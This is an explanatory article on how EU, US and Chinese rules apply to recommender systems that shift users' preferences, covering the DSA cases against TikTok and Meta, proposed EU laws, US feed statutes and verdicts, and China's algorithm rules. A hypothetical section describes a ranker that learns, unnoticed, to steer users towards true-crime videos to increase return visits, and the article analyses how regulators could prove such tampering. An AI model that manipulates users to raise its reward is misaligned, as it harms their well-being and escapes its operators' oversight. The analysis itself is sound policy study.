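Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. A platform could meet much of this duty by listing watch time as a parameter, but that would do little to help users tell whether the feed was changing their tastes.

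Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like interests. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make their choice of a non-profiled feed permanent, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled one. Leaving the profiled feed stops further personalised nudges but doesn't reverse the effects of earlier ones.

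Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring a very large platform to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of its service, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and how its recommender contributes to them. The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These articles can cover a preference shift only if it causes one of the listed harms, so a platform would probably not be liable under them if its recommender turned a million people into football fans.

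Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, and the Commission's detailed rules of 2025 list A/B test results as an example of what they can request. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok weren't giving researchers enough access even to public data, the news site European Interest reported.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

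In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against the two companies under the DSA. It announced the first in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* and a similar one in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*. It announced the latest in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject of the finding |
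|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender |
| 10 July | Meta | The same features on Instagram and Facebook |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos in the For You feed |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can contest before the Commission decides. In a final decision, the Commission could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

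The November case is the closest to preference shifting. According to the Commission, the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, and this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately picked videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

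A feedback loop of this kind can shift preferences, but the Commission's case is based on exposure and its effect on mental health, so the Commission can win without showing that anyone came to want sad videos more than before.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company had already identified part of the risk, calling it "Concentrated Content". The report rates a broad category of engagement risks as medium-high before countermeasures and medium after them. TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", which avoids showing too many similar videos in a row, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that *don't* break the rules, so the number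 of removals doesn't show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme.

The Commission wants changes to the recommenders as well as the interface. It wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of on signals like viewing time, according to Martin. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that it wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, provide effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Rewarding a ranker less for engagement would weaken its incentive to change users in ways that increase engagement, while switching off autoplay would leave that incentive unchanged.

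### Two European proposals

The Commission has also proposed two new laws, neither of which is in force. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, covers minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 9 would ban social media and video platforms from designing or running their services in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Because of the word "likely", a platform could break this rule without intending to. According to Martin, the act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials took this idea from the TikTok investigation. As described, this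 limit might still allow a ranker that gave 95% of the weight to engagement and 5% to survey answers.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect consumers of all ages. Its main prohibition, Article 10, would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Infringements could cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

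The term "economic behaviour" could cover the use of a free video app. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a design could distort that decision without selling anything. It is less clear whether a ban on manipulative interfaces extends to the ranker that chooses what appears in them.

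*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another provision, which would let people turn off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it.

### New York, California and the 2026 trials

New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) prohibits "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. The act defines these as feeds that select or rank other users' posts using information about the user or their device, whether or not anyone has shown the feed to be addictive. It makes exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user follows. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and the attorney general published a draft in September 2025.

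California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. It initially applies only to users the platform knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, the act as passed requires platforms to treat users as minors unless the platforms have reasonably determined that they are not.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the Californian law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the restriction on feeds. It reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a platform's own views and others may not, so courts have to judge each feed on its facts. The court did block a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default.

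These laws prevent personalised nudges, whatever the ranker has learned. They don't apply to adults, and they treat a feed that leads a teenager to self-harm videos the same as one that leads a teenager to chemistry lessons.

American juries have looked at harm more directly. A 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, arguing that their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, half in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case mainly about child exploitation and misleading safety claims. TikTok has since settled a case in Alabama, but EU officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own investigation.

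The Los Angeles jury found that negligent design had harmed the woman, but it didn't have to decide whether any ranker had changed what she wanted, or had learned to do so.

### China's rules

China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued rules specifically for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Article 8 forbids algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or to spend too much, and Article 18 specifically protects minors. Article 17 requires platforms to let people turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. Article 12 encourages platforms to break up runs of similar content, as TikTok's dispersion is meant to do.

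The ban on inducing addiction also covers adults and comes closer to addressing preference shifting than most Western rules do. But Article 6 requires platforms to promote "mainstream" values, so the rules mandate political steering even as they limit the commercial kind. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government.

### A ranker that learned to bring people back

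A hypothetical video platform rewards its ranker for return visits. Over a year, the ranker learns to move users towards true-crime videos, because people who like them come back more often. No engineer intended or noticed this. Some of the users now sleep badly and feel anxious.

| Rule | What the authority or claimant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, distorted decisions, significant harm | Nobody intended it, and users' alternative choices are unknown |
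| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Poor assessment or mitigation of a risk to well-being | Linking the ranker to that risk |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 (proposed) | A design likely to encourage compulsive use by minors | Separating compulsion from enthusiasm |
| Digital Fairness Act, off switch (proposed) | Foreseeable compulsive use and no way to disable the feature | Whether a learned policy is a "feature" |
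| New York and California | A personalised feed for a minor without parental consent | None that concerns preferences |
| US negligence | Careless design that harmed the claimant | Other causes of the same harm |
| China, Article 8 | A model that induces addiction | Deciding what counts as addiction |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most promising of the rules already in force. The European Commission would have to prove only that the platform hadn't properly investigated or reduced the risk, not that the ranker had learned to change users' preferences. The same test would apply to a myopic ranker that caused the same harm by accident.

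Many of the useful records are also needed to test for user tampering, such as the reward formula, selection logs and past A/B test results. For a legal case, the authority would also want surveys of users' sleep and mood, internal messages, and the risk assessment's supporting documents, which the DSA requires platforms to keep for at least three years.

A/B tests could be the most valuable evidence, because they can separate the ranker's effect from users' existing tastes. TikTok appears to have kept a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and cited by Martin. Leaving those users unprotected is hard to defend, but comparing them with other users could show how much harm the repeated exposure did.

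The Commission can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them, and can order access to its databases. An official told reporters that investigators hadn't needed TikTok's exact algorithm, which makes sense if they were checking whether the feed repeats itself. To prove that a ranker chose videos *because* they change people, an authority would need the full test for user tampering, including the second ranker.

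A platform that had never surveyed its users' interests would have no direct record of the shift. That would make it harder for a regulator to prove the effect on users, as the AI Act requires. The missing record would also count against the platform under the DSA, which obliges it to look for such effects.

### Objections

In the United States, the main obstacle to such laws is the protection of free expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to carry and promote as a form of expression, but it left open the case of feeds that respond solely to how users act online. The true-crime ranker is close to that case because it promotes whatever brings users back, regardless of topic. Rules about the signals a ranker may use are therefore easier to defend than rules about what it may show.

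Officials stress that they aren't asking TikTok to remove anything, but the company has to decide which videos are sad before it can break up a run of them. This makes the case more awkward than its defenders admit. Someone who has just lost a parent may want twenty videos about grief. The Commission proposes letting users say so explicitly, which would answer part of this objection, though perhaps not for a depressed 14-year-old.

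Vagueness is also a fair complaint. "Compulsive" and "excessive" have no agreed threshold, and a long session can mean that someone is enjoying themselves. Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable". New York and California avoid the problem by defining feeds by their use of personal data, but their definitions cover harmless feeds too. Regulators could instead ask platforms for numbers, such as how often a 15-year-old gets five dieting videos in a row, and require them to justify their limits. TikTok's report is as vague as the law, stating only that the company adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information".

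Technology companies argue that existing EU law already deals with these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* finds this superficially appealing, since Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already prohibits manipulative interfaces. But Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that existing consumer and data protection laws cover. The Digital Fairness Act would apply to every trader with an online interface.

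Enforcement is slow. According to Martin, the Commission spent two and a half years developing its methods for investigating TikTok, and a company can change its ranker many times in that period. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) calls for binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes. Such rules would be quicker to enforce but could miss behavior that a ranker learns later. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, which a ban on particular features wouldn't change.

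The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes much of the proposal but raises a different objection to the off switch, that it leaves too much of the work to users. Preference shifting makes this worse, because people whose tastes a feed has already changed are probably the least likely to turn it off, now that it shows them what they want.
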